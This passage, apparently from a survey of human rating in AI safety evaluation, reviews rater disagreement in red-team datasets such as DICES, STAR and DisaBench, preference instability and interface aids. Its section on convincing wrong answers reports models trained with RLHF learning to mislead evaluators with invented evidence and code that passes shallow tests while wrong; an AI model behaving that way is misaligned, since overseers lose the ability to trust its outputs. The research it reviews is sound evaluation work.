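The overall alpha of 0.799 is almost at the level that social scientists usually require. This doesn't show that people had become better at judging harm since 2022, because the two studies differed in several ways. Appen's annotators graded how harmful a single reply was, on a scale with a description for each point, while Anthropic's reviewers graded how successful the attacker had been over a whole conversation. The studies also used different statistics, and alpha can count small disagreements less heavily. Combining models with very different levels of harm can also raise alpha, although GPT-4o's figure was high on its own. Still, the result is good evidence that low agreement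 is not inevitable in red-team grading.

Agreement was lowest for Claude, the model with the fewest harmful replies. The annotators had marked which harmless responses were outright refusals, and Van Doren and Ford treated these as a separate category when they examined the disagreements. Across all four models, raters most often disagreed about whether a reply was a refusal or a harmless answer that engaged with the request. This accounted for more than half of the disagreements about Claude. Such disagreement could arise when an assistant declines to help with a crime but then offers legal advice. The rarity of harmful replies from Claude may also have lowered its alpha, as it would lower kappa.

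For Pixtral, more than a fifth of the disagreements were at the harmful end of the scale. These matter more for safety, because the raters differed over how serious the harm was.

The distinction between refusing and answering harmlessly became more important when Appen gave the same prompts to newer models. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) collected another 34,848 ratings from 12 annotators for *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a higher attack success rate, about 20% compared with 11%. From a harm score alone, a reader could tell that Claude had become less safe, but not that its earlier score had depended heavily on refusing. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend measuring refusal separately from harm.

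## Studies of who judges an answer harmful

Agreement among the people who reviewed Anthropic's red-team attacks in 2022 was low, with a kappa of 0.32. Low agreement can mean that raters made mistakes, or that they have different ideas of what counts as harm. Better training can correct mistakes, but training raters to agree when they hold different views only hides the difference.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement among raters. Raters may misunderstand the task, for example by grading the user's message instead of the assistant's reply. The policy may be ambiguous, as when a ban on offensive language leaves it unclear whether an assistant may quote such language in a history lesson. Or raters may understand the task and the policy but have different values. The last two causes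 overlap, because anyone who clarifies the ban has to decide whose view of what is offensive to follow.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that how to treat disagreement between raters depends on the task. Counting the words in a document has one correct answer, so any disagreement is error. Identifying sexist language draws on the rater's own experience, so some of the disagreement is information, though some also comes from carelessness. Tighter definitions can raise agreement but reduce validity. They describe researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and agreed closely with one another, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action series about a Texas Ranger.

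### DICES

Most safety datasets have three to five raters per conversation, too few to tell a minority view from a rating mistake. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited far more. They started from about 8,000 conversations, each at most five turns long, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. One part of DICES contains 990 of these conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people drawn from India and the United States. The other contains 350, all rated by the same 123 Americans.

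For the smaller part, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of people in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. They later dropped 19 people who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, which left 104.

Raters saw the whole conversation with the chatbot's last reply highlighted. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. A rater who objected only to the promotion of a brand therefore gave the same overall rating as one who saw incitement to hatred. The median time per conversation was two minutes. At that pace, 123 raters would together spend about four hours on each conversation and 1,400 hours on all 350.

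Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24. Google's safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. In 30% of this deliberately difficult sample, the experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, so a developer who relied on the majority would have passed those conversations. The reverse happened in only 4%. But these experts also write the rating guidelines, so their labels are better evidence of what Google's policy forbids than of what hurts people.

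Oesterling and colleagues reanalyzed these ratings to find out why raters disagreed. For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules that predicted an "unsafe" label from features of the conversation, and compared these with ones fitted to the expert labels. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. This was a mistake under the instructions, but an understandable one, since Aroyo and colleagues say that several of the questions were about the conversation.

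Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a hateful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy was unclear about them. Both types of disagreement lower alpha, but only the first is clearly an error. Oesterling and colleagues include all 123 raters, so some of the odd patterns may come from the 19 whom the original team dropped.

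### GRASP

Researchers balanced the groups in DICES to find out whether people of different backgrounds judge harm differently. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, tested this with two measures of agreement. The first is Krippendorff's alpha among the members of a group. The second is a similar statistic for pairs of raters in which one belongs to the group and the other does not. Dividing the first by the second gives the group association index:

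index = agreement within the group / agreement with outsiders

The index is above 1 when a group's members agree with one another more than with outsiders, below 1 when they agree more with outsiders, and exactly 1 when membership makes no difference. For White men, agreement was 0.218 within the group and 0.173 with outsiders, which gives an index of 1.26.

Internal agreement has to be divided by agreement with outsiders because a group's members can agree with each other just by agreeing with everybody. Latine women had higher internal agreement (0.238) than White men, but they also agreed more with outsiders (0.199), so their index was lower (1.20).

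To check whether such differences could arise by chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the figures. After they corrected for testing many groups, a few of which would look unusual by luck, only the index for White men in DICES remained significant. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one among all raters. Asian women had the lowest index, 0.54, so knowing that a rater was an Asian woman did little to predict her judgments. Neither age nor gender had a significant effect on its own, and comparing all men with all women would have missed the result for White men.

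These results need some caution because the pool contained nine White men and nine Asian women, so one or two unusual people could have shifted either index. Which group agreed most also depends on the statistic. Aroyo and colleagues found that it was Latine raters by alpha, but White raters by the share who chose the group's most popular answer. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* found that demographics predicted the DICES ratings only weakly, but strongly predicted those in a dataset of toxic comments.

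Even in the groups whose members agreed most, alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was below 0.25, so most of the disagreement in DICES was between people of the same background. Race and gender explain some of the disagreement, but a developer could not replace a hundred raters with one rater from each group.

### STAR

Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) used group membership to decide who should judge which attack. It first controlled the attacks themselves, whereas Anthropic's workers had chosen their own targets. For each conversation, a program filled in a template with the safety rule to break, how hard to push and the kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the template also named a target group, such as Black women. The red teamer then chose a topic and talked to the chatbot for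 an average of 16 turns.

Two raters then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", and explained their reasons in writing. If the attack targeted a group, the raters normally belonged to it. Medical professionals rated attacks on medical rules, and fact-checkers rated attacks on rules about public discourse. When the two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person with the same kind of background read both explanations and added their own rating. The researchers kept all three ratings.

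The project produced 8,360 dialogues in January 2024 and took 3,236 hours of paid work. Half of that time went on rating, or about 12 minutes per dialogue including arbitration. Assigning the targets also showed that the chatbot was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, a failure that a single overall score would hide. It was no more likely to produce hate speech about one race or gender than another.

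Matching made raters somewhat more likely to find a violation, but the size of the effect is unclear. In the paper's text, matched raters judged the rule broken in 45% of cases and unmatched raters in 30%, but in its tables the unmatched figure is 38% or 39%. Even that looks too low, because the figure combines two rules, and the unmatched rate for each is 40% or 41% in the same tables. The real gap is probably between 4 and 7 percentage points.

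| Rule | Matched raters | Unmatched raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | Significant |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | Not significant |

Only 17% of the dialogues went to both matched and unmatched raters, so some of the gap could come from differences between the dialogues. The higher rate also doesn't prove that matched raters were more accurate, since there was no outside standard for comparison. The raters' written reasons suggest that the two groups noticed different things. Members of the target group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and were more willing to accept a disclaimer as a defence. Red teamers were no more successful when the attack targeted their own group. They got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of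 those attacks and 29% of attacks on other groups, a difference that could easily be chance.

The evidence about arbitration is thinner, because Weidinger and colleagues assessed it by reading the arbitrators' explanations and did not measure how often it changed the outcome. Most arbitrators weighed both raters' arguments rather than siding with one. Their explanations also helped identify ambiguities that raters disagreed about, such as whether a story that contains a stereotype promotes it, and whether the chatbot is to blame when a user has tricked it. A developer could settle such questions in the next version of the policy. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 across all the ratings, so even chosen raters still disagreed a good deal.

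### DisaBench

Microsoft's *DisaBench* shows how much can depend on how a team settles disputes. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) developed its 12 categories of harm to disabled people with the help of workshops that more than 100 disabled people attended. They then wrote 175 prompts and collected answers from three models, making 525 prompt-answer pairs. Some of the harms are physical, as when an answer tells a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Others are less obvious. Someone with agoraphobia who asks for everything that could go wrong outdoors may get a thorough list that feeds their fear.

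Four raters with experience of disability (mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision) first rated how harmful each prompt was. They ranked the categories of prompt almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, although some gave much higher scores than others. Two of them then judged each answer harmful or safe without knowing which model had written it. They agreed less about the answers than about the categories of prompt. Their average kappa was only 0.31, and they disagreed about 143 of the 525 pairs (27.2%).

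A fifth rater settled the disputes and called 57 of the answers harmful and 86 safe. The two original raters had agreed that 67 other answers were harmful, so the final harm rate was 124 out of 525. Other rules for the disputed answers would have given very different results:

| Treatment of disputed answers | Harmful answers | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count all of them as safe | 67 | 12.8% |
| Let the fifth rater decide | 124 | 23.6% |
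| Count all of them as harmful | 210 | 40.0% |

The same ratings can give a harm rate of 13% or 40%, but the ranking of the models varied less. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest harm rate and Phi-4 the lowest, both among the undisputed answers and after the fifth rater decided the disputed ones.

The fifth rater was an expert in red teaming but had no personal experience of disability, and Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose experience matched the category. Including this rater is a weakness in a study whose premise is that such experience matters, and STAR avoided the problem by matching its arbitrators as well. The raters with experience of disability also disagreed with one another. Their kappa was 0.09 on answers that might express pity and 0.18 on those that might ignore a person's disability, while agreement was highest on physical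 harm and stereotyping. Two automated classifiers flagged only 1% and 2% of the answers that the human raters judged harmful, so low agreement among human raters is not by itself a reason to use classifiers instead.

Trained professionals can also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers to questions about mental health. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on numerical scores where 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.09 and 0.30 for the qualities they rated. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural background.

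Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such scores hides real differences of clinical philosophy. If one psychiatrist gives an answer 1 and another gives it 5, the average is 3, a score neither of them gave. This is a good argument against reporting only the average. The interviews are weaker evidence of what caused the disagreement, because people often explain their decisions inaccurately afterwards, and three psychiatrists are too few to show whether a difference comes from a school of thought or a personal habit.

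### Three ways to settle a split vote

When raters disagree, a developer still has to decide whether to change the assistant. One option is to write a single policy and require all raters to apply it. This makes results comparable across models, which is impossible if each team of raters uses its own definition of harm. It also makes the company that wrote the policy clearly responsible for the outcome. In DICES, a clearer policy could have settled whether changing the subject is an acceptable reply, and better instructions could have stopped raters from grading the user. The drawback is that raters can apply a policy consistently even if it is a bad one.

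Condorcet's jury theorem is a mathematical argument for majority voting. Suppose that an answer really is either harmful or safe, and that each rater is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three raters is then right 78% of the time, and the majority of 11 is right 92% of the time, even if none of them is an expert.

But the theorem also implies that when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If a harm is so subtle that each rater recognises it only 30% of the time, the majority of 11 raters will recognise it only 8% of the time. This could have happened in the 30% of DICES conversations that only the experts called unsafe, though the crowd may also have rejected the experts' standard. A separate, democratic argument for majority rule is that it gives everyone an equal say even when no answer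 is correct. This argument is most convincing when people who lose one vote can expect to win others, and less so for a small group that loses every time.

Separate reports by group are meant to protect such a minority. If ten of 100 raters are disabled, and only those ten find an answer about disabled people degrading, the majority calls it safe by 90 to 10. A report by group shows that every disabled rater objected. Oesterling and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in DICES. For most demographic groups, they could identify kinds of conversation that the group judged unsafe and the overall majority judged safe.

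Groups of raters are rarely unanimous, and their results are often imprecise. If three of nine raters in a group call a conversation unsafe, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points either way. Dividing the raters further by age, race and gender makes it more likely that a striking difference will appear by chance. Reporting results by group also doesn't settle what the developer should do when the groups disagree.

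### Coyne's three roles for raters

The choice between these methods depends on why the developer is asking people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. As extensions, they apply the developer's judgement to more cases than the developer has time for. As evidence, they help the developer learn a fact or a community's opinion. As authorities, they have a right to influence the decision because they represent the people it affects.

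| Role | Who should rate | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Compare with the developer's labels and with other raters | Usually a single verdict, such as a majority vote |
| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Compare raters with one another | Usually a single verdict, such as a majority vote |
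| Evidence of a community's view | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't require agreement | Report the share who object |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Don't require agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

When raters are meant to apply a developer's single policy, it makes sense to train them on worked examples and dismiss those who keep departing from the developer's labels. OpenAI did something similar for InstructGPT, an early assistant, using 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft threshold for choosing raters. The same filter would bias a survey of public opinion, because it would remove people whose opinions differ from the company's.

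The case for a majority vote differs for each of the other roles. If the question is whether a dose of medicine is correct, the vote is evidence of a fact, and a few pharmacists are better judges than a large random sample. If the question is how an assistant should handle a political controversy, Coyne would give authority to a representative panel, and the developer should accept its decision even if some members know little about the subject. Reporting results by group suits questions such as whether a song lyric is offensive, where the aim is to learn how opinions vary.

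DICES and STAR each combine several of these roles. The raters in DICES were balanced by group rather than representative of the United States, so their overall vote is neither a poll nor a decision by the public. The expert labels apply Google's policy, and the crowd's 34% disagreement with them is an error rate only if one wanted the crowd to apply that policy too. STAR asked members of a group to apply a company's rules, but Weidinger and colleagues also argue that affected communities give a more legitimate judgement. Coyne considers it inconsistent to treat raters as both extensions and authorities, because raters have no authority if the company can overrule them. STAR's design is more coherent if the company wants its rule to follow what members of the group find hateful, since their ratings are then evidence of how to apply it.

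Coyne therefore recommends dividing the work by question, with different raters and a different way of combining their votes for each. The division is not always obvious, because people can also disagree about whether a harm is a matter of fact. DisaBench would be a reasonable place to try this approach. A dispute about whether touching a hot pan will burn someone is factual and needs a correct answer. Judging whether a sympathetic sentence is pitying depends much more on the reader, so reporting that three in ten disabled raters objected to it would be more informative than adding a fifth person's verdict.

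## Experiments on whether raters' judgements are stable and correct

Two raters may disagree because they hold firm but different views, or because neither has a firm view and both would answer differently next week. Most safety datasets don't show which is the case, because each rater judges each answer only once. Researchers have therefore tested whether individual raters stand by their judgements, and whether those judgements are correct when the right answer is known.

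### Choice blindness

In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and many gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick with AI answers. Fifty people from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, each compared 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's published data. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed only one answer and asked the participant to explain in writing why they had chosen it. On four of these ten pages, it was the answer they had rejected, under a line stating that they had selected it.

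Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant was given two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one about the planet Venus. The next page swapped in the other answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% comes from a strict count, in which a swap was detected only if the participant wrote that the answer on the page was not the one they had selected. Criticising the answer was not enough. Some awareness of the swaps was shown by 40% of participants, including nine who did not object to any swap at the time but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of the written reasons fitted the original choice better than the answer on the page, so a few people may have remembered their reasons for choosing without noticing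 that the text had changed.

Wu takes the result as evidence that people construct preferences during the task rather than report settled ones. But poor memory could explain it equally well. Participants had read two unfamiliar passages once, and someone can forget which passage they chose and still choose it again. Separating the two explanations would require asking people to choose between the same pairs again later, which Wu did not do. Earlier research found that people given the face they had not chosen went on to prefer it in later choices, so a swap can also change a preference. It is unknown whether this happens with AI answers.

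The 91% is also not an error rate for preference data, because in ordinary grading the software records the rater's choice and nobody swaps the answers afterwards. The experiment does cast doubt on written reasons as a check on that choice, because reasons for the swapped answers were similar in length and timing to genuine ones.

Wu also tested how much unstable choices would matter in training, by training reward models on Anthropic's data with some of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy at predicting human choices by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong in the smaller of two models, and when 33% were wrong in the larger. Reversing the closest 30% of choices did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%, which is a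 concern because raters probably change their minds most often about close calls.

Automated graders had a different weakness. Wu tested 15 language models, and nine of them nearly always rejected the claim when falsely told they had preferred the other answer. But when the experimenter correctly stated a model's choice and pressed it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

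### Absent, constructed and genuine preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had judged the same thing more than once. They distinguish several reasons why a rating might change:

- **Absent preference:** The rater has no view and gives a number because the task requires one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random between surveys.
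- **Constructed preference:** The rater forms a view on the spot, and it depends on which considerations come to mind.
- **Genuine preference:** The rater has a real view, which usually stays much the same over time and when the question is reworded.
- **Measurement error:** The rater misreads the answer or misunderstands the scale.

In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where one person had given the same answer from the same model scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases, including this one, to absent preferences.

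They classed another 14 cases as constructed. In one of these, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. Four cases looked like measurement error, and one looked like a genuine view that the rater had not settled.

These proportions don't show how common each type is, because the researchers selected only cases in which the score had changed. They also relied partly on the subject to judge whether a rater had no preference. They put all 18 inconsistent scores for greetings and similar small talk in the no-preference category because they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another, but careless clicks could have produced the same scores.

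Their second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how harmful requests to an AI were. The researchers found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from wording. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other version.

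Large differences were rare (5%) for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and most common (24%) for two requests about a reactor. But some raters may have had good reason to score the reactor requests differently. One involved ignoring alarms, while the other was about maximising power output, which sounds more like ordinary engineering. The request about ignoring alarms scored 15 points higher on average. If the wording had raised and lowered scores at random, the averages would have been about equal.

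### Removing inconsistent raters

Filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100, according to the paper's headline figures. The details of the analysis suggest smaller effects.

The more consistent half of the raters rated content as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by 13 points. If the two halves gave equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

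For the majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, with a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% seems to combine the two counts. If so, removing inconsistent raters would have changed about 11% of labels, which is still a lot for a decision about what is safe.

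Whether the filter also removes legitimate minority views depends on how it defines inconsistency. It does not test whether raters repeat their own judgements. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

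A low ratio means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. If one rater gives 90 to every prompt about drugs and 10 to every prompt about money, the ratio is 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. A second rater gives 90 to requests for help with a crime and 10 to requests for help staying safe, whatever the theme. This rater's scores vary about as much within each theme as they do overall, so the ratio is close to 1. The filter would remove the second rater first, even if that person would give the same scores again next week.

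The second rater may be more useful for safety work, which often requires distinguishing a question about a safe dose from one about a lethal dose. Inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of -0.65, so the filter also tends to remove lenient raters. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements are biased towards leniency. But lenient raters may instead look more closely at the details of each request, and this measure can't distinguish between the two explanations.

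Age, politics, religion and other traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably does not exclude the views of one demographic group. It could still exclude an opinion that people in every group share. The researchers say they don't know whether filtering improves the reward models that developers train on the ratings.

Repeating questions would be a fairer test, because raters with unusual opinions would pass as long as they gave the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project, which most developers can afford. Repeats would not identify raters who misunderstand a question in the same way both times.

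### Single ratings and preferences from the same people

Developers often collect preferences because they assume people choose between answers more reliably than they score them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this by having the same people judge the same answers both ways. They took 720 conversations from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with two possible answers. Their 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, scored each answer from 1 to 5. At a different time and in a different order, they chose the better answer in each pair or said they had no preference. Two people judged each item.

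To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out which answer each person's scores favoured. Neither format produced clearly more agreement:

| Agreement between two raters on the better answer | From single ratings | From direct preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 54% | 59% |
| Same verdict, or at least one had no preference | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Direct preferences gave slightly more exact matches, but also more outright contradictions (19% compared with 14%). For the numerical scores, kappa was 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for the strength of preferences. These two values are less directly comparable, because scoring one answer is a different task from judging how much better it is than another.

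Raters were not much more consistent with themselves than with each other. The verdict implied by a person's scores matched their direct choice 60% of the time, almost exactly as often as two different people agreed when choosing directly, though the corresponding kappa was higher, at 0.50. Only 12% of the verdicts were opposites, so in most mismatches the rater had a preference in one format and none in the other.

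Changing the format also changed which items raters disagreed on. Only about a quarter of the items with strong disagreement in one format had it in the other. A developer who discards disputed items may therefore be removing items that don't suit the format rather than items that are inherently ambiguous. Raters judged general "quality", which was deliberately left undefined, so a precise safety question might have produced more agreement in both formats.

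### A proposed audit of raters' stress

A rater's judgement could also change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under prolonged stress may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. An assistant trained on their choices might then reassure someone in a crisis without directing them towards help. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for an audit, and reports no data from raters.

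Averaging raters' judgements would not remove such a bias, because the raters share it. Suppose, for illustration, that raters make 20% of their choices under stress, and that stress raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall chance then rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less is known about people who compare answers.

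The proposed pilot would measure the emotional style of three versions of one language model, so it would not test the claim about raters either. A direct test needs records of the same raters over time, or an experiment comparing their choices under neutral and stressful conditions.

### Convincing wrong answers

A rater's judgements can be consistent but wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether raters were correct, using tasks with known answers. In a reading task, a small model produced an answer to a two-choice question about a long passage, with an argument for that answer. Thirty-five people from Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes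 to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

Wen and colleagues had people judge answers from each model's pre-RLHF and post-RLHF versions, without telling them which version they were seeing. For the reading task, they trained one model with a reward model built for that task and another with a general reward model built from public votes on chatbots. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how the students checked programs.

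| Task | Wrong decisions, before → after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but people approved their answers more often. In the first reading experiment, evaluators did worse than chance. Evaluators had not reduced their effort, since they used the full three minutes with both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained programming model's code. The reading model had learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, even when the code was wrong.

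In the programming task, the students' judgements correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with whether the program worked (0.49). Because the students tended to check programs in the same way, with two or three simple tests, they tended to miss the same faults, and a filter for consistency would not have removed these shared errors.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in how the models were trained. The software cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage, so their scores could reflect whether an argument sounded right but not whether the passage supported it. In the programming task, the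 software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original model's had stayed at about 50%. When they reintroduced the problems with missing text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement required the full passage.

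However, that last test did not reproduce the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. This conflicts with their claim that the missing text alone caused it. The newer model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, meant to imitate raters who can't check a long text, but the original paper does not mention it.

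The replication greatly weakens the case that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is weaker evidence about the raters, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. People in the original study still accepted more of the persuasive wrong answers, whatever produced them. The time limit probably contributed to their mistakes. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators might have made fewer mistakes with more time or an interface that pointed them to the relevant lines.

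## Showing raters where two answers differ

To compare two long answers, a rater has to read both, remember what they contain and work out where they disagree. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that automates part of this work by breaking each answer into short claims and linking similar claims across the two. The design follows the decomposition principle, a finding from the 1970s that people often judge a complicated question more accurately when they judge its parts separately.

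### How the interface works

Suppose someone asks during a power cut whether a camping stove can heat the living room. Answer A is "Yes, a camping stove will warm a small room quickly. Put it on a flat, stable surface and keep children away from it." Answer B is "Yes, a camping stove will heat a small room. Put it on a flat surface and close the doors to keep the heat in."

DxHF first splits the answers. A program divides each one into sentences, and the language model GPT-4o breaks each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information, keeping the original words as far as possible. A second model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation. The interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey, and the rater can sort the list by relevance. Finally, DxHF links claims that are similar in meaning and labels each link with a keyword. The result might look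 like this, with invented relevance scores in brackets:

| Claims in A | Claims in B | Link |
|---|---|---|
| A camping stove will warm a small room quickly (0.9) | A camping stove will heat a small room (0.9) | Heating |
| Put it on a flat, stable surface (0.5) | Put it on a flat surface (0.5) | Surface |
| Keep children away from it (0.3) | | None |
| | Close the doors to keep the heat in (0.7) | None |

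The rater can now concentrate on the two claims without a link. A burning stove gives off carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas, and closing the doors lets it build up. A rater who knows this will choose A. Linked claims need attention too, because they are about the same thing but may contradict each other. For example, DxHF would probably link "Open a window" to "Keep the windows shut".

Raters can also hide the claims and read only the full answers. In either view, they finish by choosing A or B. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) lists this output as a binary preference, so the data would record that the rater chose A but not that the closed doors were the reason.

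### The trial

Shi and colleagues recruited 160 people from Prolific, who each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with a plain side-by-side display. Participants chose the more helpful answer in each pair and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it, or about one more correct choice in every 21 comparisons. A difference this large would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.03). Judgements took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF, which adds about 6 pence per comparison at the trial's pay of £12 an hour.

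"Accuracy" here means agreement with the choices Anthropic's crowdworkers made when they judged the same answers for helpfulness. The trial shows that DxHF brought people closer to those choices, which are not necessarily correct. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so even excellent raters might not have scored much above 66%.

The trial also included only ten comparisons. With 160 participants, the result would probably hold for other people judging the same ten pairs, but it may not hold for other questions. Shi and colleagues did not test safety, and they had removed questions that call for specialist knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal, so a question about mixing medicines would not have qualified.

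The gain was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, among the 138 participants left after the researchers excluded those who rated their certainty at 5. This fits the theory that decomposition helps most when people are unsure. But participants rated their certainty after using the interface, which may have changed how sure they felt. If the researchers excluded whole participants rather than single judgements, the figures imply that the other 22 people did about six points worse with DxHF. That group is too small to show that the interface harms confident raters, but researchers should check this in a larger trial.

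Before the trial, Shi and colleagues simulated raters with a language model. Splitting the answers into claims helped when the simulated raters were least consistent, but this may be partly an effect of how the scores were combined. The simulation used the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between the two answers' scores multiplied by a number β that sets how consistently the rater picks the higher-scoring answer. The language model scored a whole answer from 0 to 1, but for split answers the published formula adds up the scores of all the claims, although the paper calls the result an average. Suppose answer A is better by 0.1 as a whole, and also by 0.1 on each of ten claims. Adding up the claims makes the gap 1 instead of 0.1. With β at 1, the chance of choosing A then rises from 52% to 73%, even though the simulated rater understands the answers no better.

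Another 36 people tried the full version of DxHF, a version without links, and a version without the shading for relevance. They rated the full version most useful, at 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.94 without links and 3.81 without shading. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 65.7% without links, but that is a difference of only one judgement out of 108, so there is no real evidence yet that the links made people more accurate.

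### Marking translation errors side by side

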